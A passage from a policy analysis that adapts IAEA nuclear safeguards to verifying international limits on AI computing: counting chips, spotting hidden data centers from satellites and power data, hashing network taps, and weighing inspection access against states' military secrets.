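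| 4, purpose | Selective checks, questions, closed sites | The same, with the same ban on systematic verification |
| 4, notice | 24 hours, or two on a site already under inspection | Two hours, and no computing equipment may leave after the notice |
| 5, places | Declared places, and others the agency names | The same |
| 6, activities | Samples first at a place the agency names | Electricity records and thermal images first, then entry to count chips |
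| 9, wide areas | Regional sampling, once the Board approves | Regional surveys of electricity use, once the governing body approves |

The manufacturing section of a declaration could be short. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Planning ten years ahead makes sense for reactors, but few AI companies know where they will build in 2036.

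Article 6 is the hard part to apply to AI, because Baker sees no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling. Chips leave no particles behind. If an operator had trained a model on 1,000 chips and then removed the 125 servers that held them, an inspector would find empty racks and spare cooling capacity but no evidence of the training. The operator might say that an order had been canceled.

This makes inspections more intrusive and less conclusive. At a suspected nuclear site, inspectors may be able to answer the question with a few wipes before they have to tour the building. At a suspected data center, they would soon need to go inside, which states will be more reluctant to allow. Arriving late also matters more, so the draft shortens the notice and forbids removals. A two-hour rule might be unworkable in the United States if an owner demanded a warrant, so the government might have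 to guard the exits while a judge considered the request.

Electricity use is the closest substitute for the particles of nuclear material that safeguards inspectors look for. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s running for 290 days would use about 97 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 9,000 American homes use in a year. A utility's records would still show this use after the chips were removed. But the records wouldn't identify what had used the power, and in many countries the government owns the utility.

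### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping new chips inside the monitored system, preventing violations at monitored sites, and finding hidden capacity. They expect efforts to find hidden capacity to fail first as the amount of computing that matters falls. Their analysis, published in July 2026, covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

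The table combines their findings with the earlier figure of 2.9 million H100-days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than the specimen data center uses.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large substation, long rows of cooling units | 29 days | 7 hours |
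| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant that is unusually large for the building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 79 years | 290 days |

Satellites are best at finding large sites because their cooling equipment is hard to overlook. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use ordinary air-cooled chillers, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with standard air conditioning.

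The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is thin because it comes largely from one open-source program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better, but their estimate is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. They could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

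Satellite detection may be good enough at present for a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A single site would need about 8,000 H100s to cross that ceiling within a year, which is close to the size that satellites can pick out. Satellites fall far short for the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft treaty, because 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a supermarket could reach it in a month.

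The first conclusion may not last either, since better algorithms would let ever smaller sites reach the same ability.

### Clues from power, heat, purchases and people

An inspectorate would use electricity data as well as images. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Scher and colleagues think electricity data would be easier to share with inspectors than most intelligence, because it is less sensitive. They compare the power demand of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. The transmission lines for such a site are visible even on public satellite images.

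A steady load does not prove that a building contains AI chips. Smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can look similar in the records. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

According to Scher and Thiergart, infrared images may show that a data center is running, because its temperature stays within a narrow range throughout the day, but satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart also mention geophysical methods that intelligence services already use to detect underground construction.

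Purchases may be more specific evidence of a hidden data center, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to find hidden sites. A forum post, *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, compares this to how banks look for money laundering by combining scattered records. Its author mentions acquaintances who built a tool to estimate Ukraine's computing capacity from the government's procurement website. This method would work best in countries that publish such records, but inspectors are probably more worried about countries that don't.

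Employees could also report a hidden site, particularly if the agreement protected them from punishment. A large project involves builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might report it. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so this source, like the others, is less useful for finding them.

Each of these clues produces false alarms, and inspectors can visit only a limited number of places. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018. About 3 percent of them, or 177,000, had central chillers, the kind of cooling a 1,000-chip site would use. If analysts could rule out 99 percent of those without a visit, inspectors would still have to visit nearly 1,800 buildings in the United States alone. The IAEA carries out roughly 150 complementary access visits a year worldwide.

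### Measuring Huawei's Horinger site from outside

Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centers shows roughly what outsiders can learn without any right of inspection. Its *Methodology* describes finding sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. The researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation.

They then estimate the number of chips from the cooling equipment. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat these can remove. From this they calculate the power available to the computers. Finally, they divide that figure by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server, assuming the type of chip the company was probably installing at the time.

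One example is a campus Huawei is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. The researchers inferred that it was running from the colored streaks that moving fan blades leave on satellite images. In May 2026 they judged a second building operational, partly because cars were parked outside. They judged a third operational by August, which nearly doubled the estimated capacity.

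*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world. Even a large error in that estimate would leave Horinger much smaller than Colossus 2.

An inspector checking a declaration would need more precision. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Horinger, that gives a range of 121 to 238 megawatts, or about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if the assumptions about the chips are right. The estimate also relies on a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the area are in use. If all the racks were in use, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. These images would immediately reveal an undeclared campus of this size, but if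 Huawei declared 81,000 H100-equivalents there, they would not reveal another 10,000 that it had left out.

Horinger is also an easy case, since Huawei did not hide it. Construction started with an official ceremony, and the local government announced progress. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI works mostly from public sources, gives priority to large sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. But it warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together have significant capacity, and that some Amazon buildings with tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

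Misidentifying the equipment can produce much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reasonably recommends using such images alongside other verification methods.

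### Chips sold before the agreement

Satellites look for buildings, but inspectors could also start from the chips. Every state's first declaration would have to account for chips that companies had bought, resold, moved and scrapped before anyone was keeping an international register. South Africa's inspectors solved a similar problem by calculating what the enrichment plant could have made. For chips, the calculation would be:

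**chips unaccounted for = chips ever produced − chips destroyed − chips declared**

Koopmanschap and Barten give a first estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. With more work, investigators could probably trace many of these too, which might leave around a million. That figure is a rough upper limit on what a hidden cluster could contain, though nobody suggests that a million chips are in one secret data center.

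Inspectors would have to estimate past sales, so the opening balance of chips would be uncertain, like the accounts of a plutonium plant. A 1 percent error in the production or scrapping figures would amount to about 200,000 chips, six times the number needed to complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in 90 days.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. They could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under six days, but a run of 10<sup>26</sup> would take about a year and a half.

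False sales records may still help inspectors. If a manufacturer's records show that 500 chips went to a company, and no state declares their serial numbers, inspectors know which company to question first. The agreement would have to give them access to these records. It might also need an amnesty, since a state that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that somebody had broken American export law. Without an amnesty, the owners of smuggled chips, which inspectors most want to find, would have the strongest reason to stay silent.

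New chips should be easier to control. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines to record their output, checking the materials that factories buy, and monitoring factory exits. If these measures worked, a hidden stock of chips could not grow after the agreement took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to be needed only at the start.

That head start could last for years, however. At the failure rate Meta recorded, about three-quarters of a hidden stock of chips would still work after three years, even if nobody could repair the faulty ones. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, reaching a given level of ability would by then take one twenty-seventh of the computation, so the remaining chips could do about 20 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. A halt that also slowed algorithm research would reduce this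 figure, but inspectors could not assume that an old hidden stock had become harmless.

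## Checking what chips are used for without exposing secrets

Even if inspectors found every chip in a country, they would not know what the chips had computed. An operator could use declared chips for a forbidden training run. This is similar to what nuclear inspectors call misuse, in which a state uses a declared nuclear facility to make or process material it has not reported.

### What misuse leaves behind

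An operator could misuse a research reactor by placing pieces of natural uranium, called targets, around the core. Once some of the uranium has become plutonium, the operator removes the targets before the next inspection. The accounts still balance because the declared fuel stays in place and the targets were never recorded. Iraq did this on a small scale at Tuwaitha in the 1980s and obtained a few grams of plutonium. The IAEA considers reactors with more than about 25 megawatts of heat output large enough to make 8 kg of plutonium a year this way, so it monitors them more closely.

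Such a scheme is hard to hide completely. The targets come out intensely radioactive, so staff need shielded containers to move them and a shielded cell to dissolve them. Both collect particles that inspectors can pick up by wiping with a cloth. The state also needs a place to store the plutonium.

A chip keeps no comparable record of its use. An H100 used for three months on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. A chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, and the operator can delete the logs.

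Inspectors therefore learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. If they have accounted for all of a state's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, none is left over for a bomb. But in the example data center in State Y, the developer that rents 12,000 of the 20,000 chips could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eight months. Afterward, all 20,000 chips would still be in their racks and pass every identity check.

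### Confidentiality in nuclear inspections

To learn what chips have computed, inspectors would need access that could expose model weights, training methods and customers' data, which AI companies guard most carefully. Nuclear companies once had similar worries. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to foreign competitors.

INFCIRC/153 obliges the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organization or person. It may give its Board and staff specific information, but only as much as they need to apply the agreement. Sensitive drawings can stay on the state's premises for the same reason. The Additional Protocol also requires rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff who see it, and procedures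 for dealing with leaks.

Enrichment plants are the closest parallel to data centers, because inspectors have to confirm how a state uses its centrifuges without learning how to build them. Under an arrangement from 1983, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, a limited number of times a year. They follow agreed routes and look for changes in the pipes that might allow higher enrichment. Some plants have used an instrument that shows only whether the gas in a pipe is low-enriched.

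Article 7 of the Additional Protocol extends this approach to other places through managed access. A state can request it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons. The state can also name in advance the places where it may do so. However, managed access must still allow inspectors to obtain credible assurance that the place has no undeclared material or activities, and to resolve the question that brought them there.

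The Protocol does not list what a host may hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention's own managed access rules allow hosts to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Hosts can also let inspectors choose at random which rooms to see.

### One visit to a data center

Suppose State Y has declared that only 16 cables, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, join the two halls of its example data center. A supplier's records show that the operator has since bought 500 more. The 10,000 chips in one hall can send a combined 4,000 terabits per second. The declared cables could carry only 0.3 percent of that to the other hall, but all 516 could carry about 10 percent. Inspectors ask to visit to find out whether the operator has joined the halls to train one model on all 20,000 chips.

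| Part of the site | What the host hides | What the host shows |
|---|---|---|
| Server aisles | Customers' names and the design of custom equipment | The number of racks and the cables leaving them |
| Control room | All screens, which staff switch off | The room itself |
| Ducts between the halls | Nothing | Every cable, with its type and both ends |
| Network switches | Settings and customer labels | The ports that connect to the other hall |
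| Parts store | Prices and customers' orders | Any box the inspectors choose |

The inspectors count 16 cables in the ducts and find the other 500 in the store, still in their boxes. The operator says the 500 are for the 8,000 chips due in March, which matches the declaration. If the inspectors suspected that a cover concealed a cable, the host would have to let them check another way, such as by having a technician trace the cable in front of them. The inspectors settle the question without any code or customer's name being exposed.

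But the inspectors still don't know what the developer's 12,000 chips are doing. Its engineers might be using them to answer users' questions or to train a model with a method that tolerates slow links. The pattern of power use may help distinguish training from inference, but it is too coarse to show whether a particular run is forbidden.

### Declared uses, undeclared uses and six layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four coauthors adapted an IAEA framework to this problem. They considered only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Suppose the developer in State Y declares that its chips spent the year answering questions with an approved model. Inspectors would need to establish four things:

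- The declaration is accurate, so the chips really used that model to produce those answers.
- The declared use follows the rules. An honest declaration can describe a violation, such as using a model that never passed a required safety test.
- The declared work accounts for the chips' time, leaving no room for a secret training run.
- Nobody has a hidden data center or a large hidden collection of chips.

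A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks and would choose the weakest, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. A state might also split a forbidden run, doing half in unreported hours at a declared site and half at a hidden one. Baker and coauthors suggest setting each check's threshold below the overall limit, perhaps at half of it, to catch such combinations.

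They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run and sign the record | A capable state may break them |
| Network taps | Separate devices monitor data passing between chips | The most thorough versions need redesigned network equipment |
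| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted computers check whether the declared work explains them | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | A cheater may use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence themselves | Other states cannot easily check it |

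States could use the last three of the six layers almost immediately, while the technical layers need much more research. But the layers are not fully independent, because a small team that kept its secret well could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and much intelligence work at once. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret, though fewer people will need to know about it as AI takes over more of the engineering.

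### How the technical checks work

The chips themselves would provide the most direct evidence. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software can use a secret key in the chip to sign reports on which code and data produced a model, a process called attestation. Some chips also offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this approach in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

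However, a capable state with physical access might defeat these protections, as it might the keys that identify chips. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing just 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

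Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to the data center's network, called taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Taps between chips would reveal the most about a computation, but much of the networking equipment there is proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps on the data center's outside connections are easier to install. They could detect a secretly trained model being sent out of the data center, but they would not prevent the training itself.

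A full copy of this traffic would give away the company's secrets, so the taps would send inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from any amount of data. In practice, nobody can work backward from the hash to the data or find other data with the same hash. The operator keeps the data. If inspectors later ask for a particular piece, the operator has to produce exactly what passed through the cable, because anything else wouldn't match the hash the inspectors already have.

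Inspectors can then repeat part of the declared computation on computers they trust and compare the results. Suppose a developer divides a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into 100,000 equal segments and saves the model after each one. If 1 percent of the segments were false, repeating 230 random segments would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, just as with missing chips. This would take about 6,700 H100-days, so 1,000 trusted chips could finish in a week. But saving a model with a trillion weights 100,000 times would take at least 200 petabytes of storage. Using 10,000 longer segments would cut the storage to a tenth, but inspectors would have to repeat ten times as much computation.

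Even when a developer reports its results honestly, they may not match exactly when reproduced, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The check therefore has to allow small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit. The developer might also design data that appears to reproduce a result it never computed. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch such tricks.

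Repeating declared work also does not show whether the chips did anything else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors would compare the total work declared with the power used and other measurements. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5 percent error in that comparison over a year amounts to 1.8 million chip-days, enough for 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cheater could hide almost two-thirds of a training run at a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 63 complete runs at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

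### A neutral data center and the designs of 2026

In July 2025, a group led from the University of Oxford proposed combining these methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small sites, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that an agreement would have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses. The system would work in four steps:

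1. Verification devices in each data center's network, or the chips' own confidential computing features, produce hashes of the code, data and results.
2. The states that signed the agreement jointly build, guard and maintain a neutral data center.
3. The operator sends its encrypted data there, and the inspectors send their tests, which may also be secret.
4. Computers at the neutral site check the data against the hashes, run the tests and release only the result.

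Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months, but chips with new security features would take several years to become common. The neutral data center may be the hardest part, because it would hold the most valuable secrets of rival states in one place. Harack and colleagues say research is still needed on how to build a center that could keep those secrets safe from everyone.

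Researchers have designed parts of the system in detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for the outside connections of a data center with 100,000 chips or more. The gateway would hash the content of all traffic. Because an operator could hide messages in the unused parts of data packets or in their timing, it would also rewrite those parts and disguise the timing. Even a hidden channel as slow as 1 megabit per second could leak a 2-terabyte model in about six months.

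The gateway also has to protect the operator from the inspectors, whose electronics might secretly send out more than hashes. A simple glass splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator could calculate the same hashes and check that nothing else was leaving, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Their design covers only collecting evidence, not repeating computations or testing for compliance.

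*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working draft that Cankaya wrote at MIRI, proposes a way to carry out these remaining steps without a neutral data center. Confidential data would never leave the operator's site, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the operator would feed the matching data into a sealed room on the site, where each side would have its own computers. Both sets of computers would repeat the computation, and the system would release a result only if their outputs matched. The aim is to install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

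Cankaya avoids jointly trusted chips partly because of experience in nuclear arms control. Researchers in that field have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's design still depends on guards, cameras and regular inspections to ensure nobody bypasses the taps. It also leaves open how inspectors would tell a technical fault from deliberate cheating.

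Both documents describe designs, not working systems. Before an inspectorate could rely on these designs, engineers would have to build the devices, let hostile experts attack them, and test them in a busy data center. Inspectors would also need to take samples during a training run, perhaps every day, to find a violation in time to stop it.

### Access that reassures also reveals

States may refuse inspections even when the technology works. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects cheating. If τ is below some minimum, the other state will be tempted to cheat. But closer monitoring also reveals other military secrets, and above some maximum the monitoring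 state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if:

**τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>**

The minimum amount of inspection needed for a deal rises if cheating would work faster or bring a larger advantage. The maximum a state would accept falls if the inspected buildings contain other secrets. If inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

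Confidentiality rules are of little use if a state believes that some inspectors are spies, as Iraq showed in the 1990s. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that hid Iraq's weapons programs, but that service also protected Saddam personally. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the visits even after it had suspended its programs, and the United States took this as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

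Civilian nuclear plants are easier to monitor without exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that plants making fissile material are large, few in number and hard to disguise, whereas a state could turn the material into a weapon at any of many military bases. Monitoring the plants therefore reveals fewer secrets. Whether data centers are equally easy to monitor depends on who uses them. A site that serves only shoppers and students has few military secrets, but an intelligence agency can also use the same chips.

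### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop developing AI. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, assumes both states want to avoid surprises. If one expected a decisive advantage from being first, it would have little reason to agree.

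Daley begins with the early 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

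According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one event was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 50 percent with three inspections and 81 percent with seven. Scientists could calculate this improvement, but they could not calculate whether it was worth four more visits by foreign inspectors.

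Daley expects the same dispute over chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation on it. Daley uses the paper's comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognize, with biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data center is as visible as a silo, but like the tank, it can serve both civilian and military purposes.

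A state that fears spying might restrict inspectors' access, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would make the state fear spying even more. Better AI could make the problem worse, because the tools that detect forbidden training can also extract other secrets from the same data.

### Whether privacy-preserving methods solve the problem

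Harack and colleagues reply that a system that proved compliance without leaking anything would, in theory, remove the trade-off, though they expect any real system to fall short. There is a precedent in arms control. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify limits on medium-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. Negotiators then devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987.

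Suppose a system checks a million pieces of work a day and releases one "yes" or "no" for each. Even if dishonest inspectors designed every test to steal information, they would receive at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, a day. At that rate, copying a 2-terabyte AI model would take about 44,000 years.

But a description of a valuable new training method might fit into 10 kilobytes, which the same inspectors could extract in about two hours. The operator would therefore want to see the tests in advance or limit what they examine. That would weaken the tests, because a developer who knows them can prepare a model to pass.

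Some military secrets are even shorter, such as the "yes" or "no" of whether a rival has started an unusually large project this month. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outage records could show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine such reports with satellite images and purchasing records, or store them until better AI could interpret them.

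Privacy-preserving methods therefore make it much easier to check what chips are used for without exposing model weights or customers' data, but they help much less with keeping military activity secret. This limitation matters little for a rule that requires a chip inventory. For a ceiling on training, inspectors would need to examine large computations, and for a halt they would need to do so at every large site, including military ones. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment. They also propose research on data centers in shipping containers, which a military could move to secret locations while monitoring continued.

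Daley wants independent experts to measure how much secret information each method leaks, including when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. Researchers have already done this for six limited tasks, but not for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so Daley suggests that governments, companies and outside scientists start with short trials before anyone negotiates a treaty.

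## Which states accept inspection, who inspects, and what follows a violation

Inspectors can count chips and check how they are used only in states that have agreed to let them in. In the nuclear field, states have accepted very unequal obligations. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, have accepted some of the lightest.

### Three kinds of safeguards agreement

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes have voluntary offer agreements. Each state lists civilian plants that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency selects a few. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have item-specific agreements, often because a foreign supplier insisted. These agreements cover only particular reactors, materials or equipment.

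| Agreement | States in 2024 | What the IAEA may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Plants it selects from the state's own list |
| Item-specific | 3 | The reactors, material and equipment named in the agreement |

Item-specific agreements can leave out the most important sites. Israel's covers a US-supplied research reactor but not the one at Dimona, where most experts believe Israel made plutonium for weapons. India divided its plants into civilian and military as part of its 2008 nuclear deal with the United States, and put 14 of 22 reactors under safeguards. A state that divided its data centers this way could let inspectors into every civilian site and train its most advanced models at the military ones.

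The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and 191 in 2025. Its workload in 2025 included nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Data centers could quickly exceed some of these numbers. Two sites with 100,000 chips each have 25,000 servers between them, so putting one seal on each server would require more seals than the IAEA verifies worldwide in a year.

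Even among states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA can give its full assurance for fewer than half. This assurance, called the broader conclusion, means the agency found that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use and saw no sign of a secret program. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025. It was still evaluating another 63 with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. By June 2026, Japan's mission in Vienna counted 140 states with both, after Guinea and Somalia joined. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for states that still have the original small quantities protocol.

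### Exemptions for national security and military use

The United States first offered to accept safeguards in 1967, largely to answer West German and Japanese complaints that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not American ones. The offer was not meant to restrain the US weapons program. The US Additional Protocol lets the government refuse access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. This goes further than managed access, under which a host may hide secrets but must still help inspectors settle their question. China's protocol is narrower still and mainly requires reports on its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

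A similar exclusion could remove much of the AI industry from inspection, because cloud companies rent computers to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to ordinary customers. If a military customer used 500 of the 20,000 chips in the example data center in State Y, the government might claim that the whole building was exempt from inspection. An agreement could prevent this by requiring states to keep military work in separate halls.

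States without nuclear weapons also have a military exemption. Their promise is not to make nuclear explosives, and a submarine reactor is not an explosive. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT permits. The state must first agree on an arrangement with the IAEA, and it must:

- promise that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards;
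- specify, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply;
- keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material;
- return the material to safeguards when it goes back to peaceful use.

The IAEA does not approve the military activity itself or receive classified information about it. No state has yet completed such an arrangement, but Australia and Brazil plan nuclear-powered submarines. The European Union reports that consultations with states planning naval reactors continued in 2025. The exemption worries many arms control experts because US submarines, which Australia intends to buy, run on weapons-grade uranium.

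A military exemption like paragraph 14 would be riskier for chips than for submarine fuel. Submarine fuel normally stays in a sealed reactor for years, and a state would have to cut the reactor open to remove it. If a state withdrew 50,000 H100s for military use and reported only their number, it could use them to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days, and then do another. A limit on the number of exempt chips would help only if it were well below the number needed for a forbidden run.

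Comprehensive safeguards have never bound the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. An AI agreement modeled on them would require both countries to accept more oversight than they ever have for their nuclear industries. Both admit foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they do not reject them on principle, but US law allows the president to refuse a surprise inspection under that treaty on grounds of national security.

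### What a compute bargain could offer

Defenders of the nuclear model can reply that states accept unequal rules if they get enough in return. States without nuclear weapons got access to reactor technology and some confidence that their neighbors were not building bombs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes access to advanced chips as the main reward. Only states whose AI regulation met an international agency's standards could import them.

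Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that suppliers could enforce this more easily than nuclear suppliers enforce their rules. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The offer would attract a country that has no chip industry and wants to build data centers. It would give the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, almost no reason to join. China would have some reason to join, but less as its own chips improved.

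Rewarding states with chips also spreads the technology that inspectors have to watch. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. To avoid repeating this, an AI agreement could offer access to finished models over the internet instead of chips, much as nuclear suppliers offer reactor fuel instead of enrichment plants. But a supplier can cut off access to a model in minutes. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their fuel supply through no fault of their own, and a reserve of computing power in several countries could similarly protect states that lose access to models.

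Belfield mentions a French proposal called "1% AI", which would fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. If that meant 1 percent of the world's chips, the reserve would hold about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or 5,000 for each of 100 countries, which is enough to run useful models for many people. With its share, a country would need about 19 months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is slow enough for inspectors to notice, but less than six days to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A strict limit on training would therefore make sharing chips much harder. Scher and colleagues would instead preserve access to current AI applications, a smaller but safer reward.

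States without frontier AI might also value the information from inspections. They are exposed to accidents and attacks involving other countries' models, but now learn mostly what the developers choose to publish. With a seat on the governing board and access to inspectors' findings, they would learn things they could not easily find out alone.

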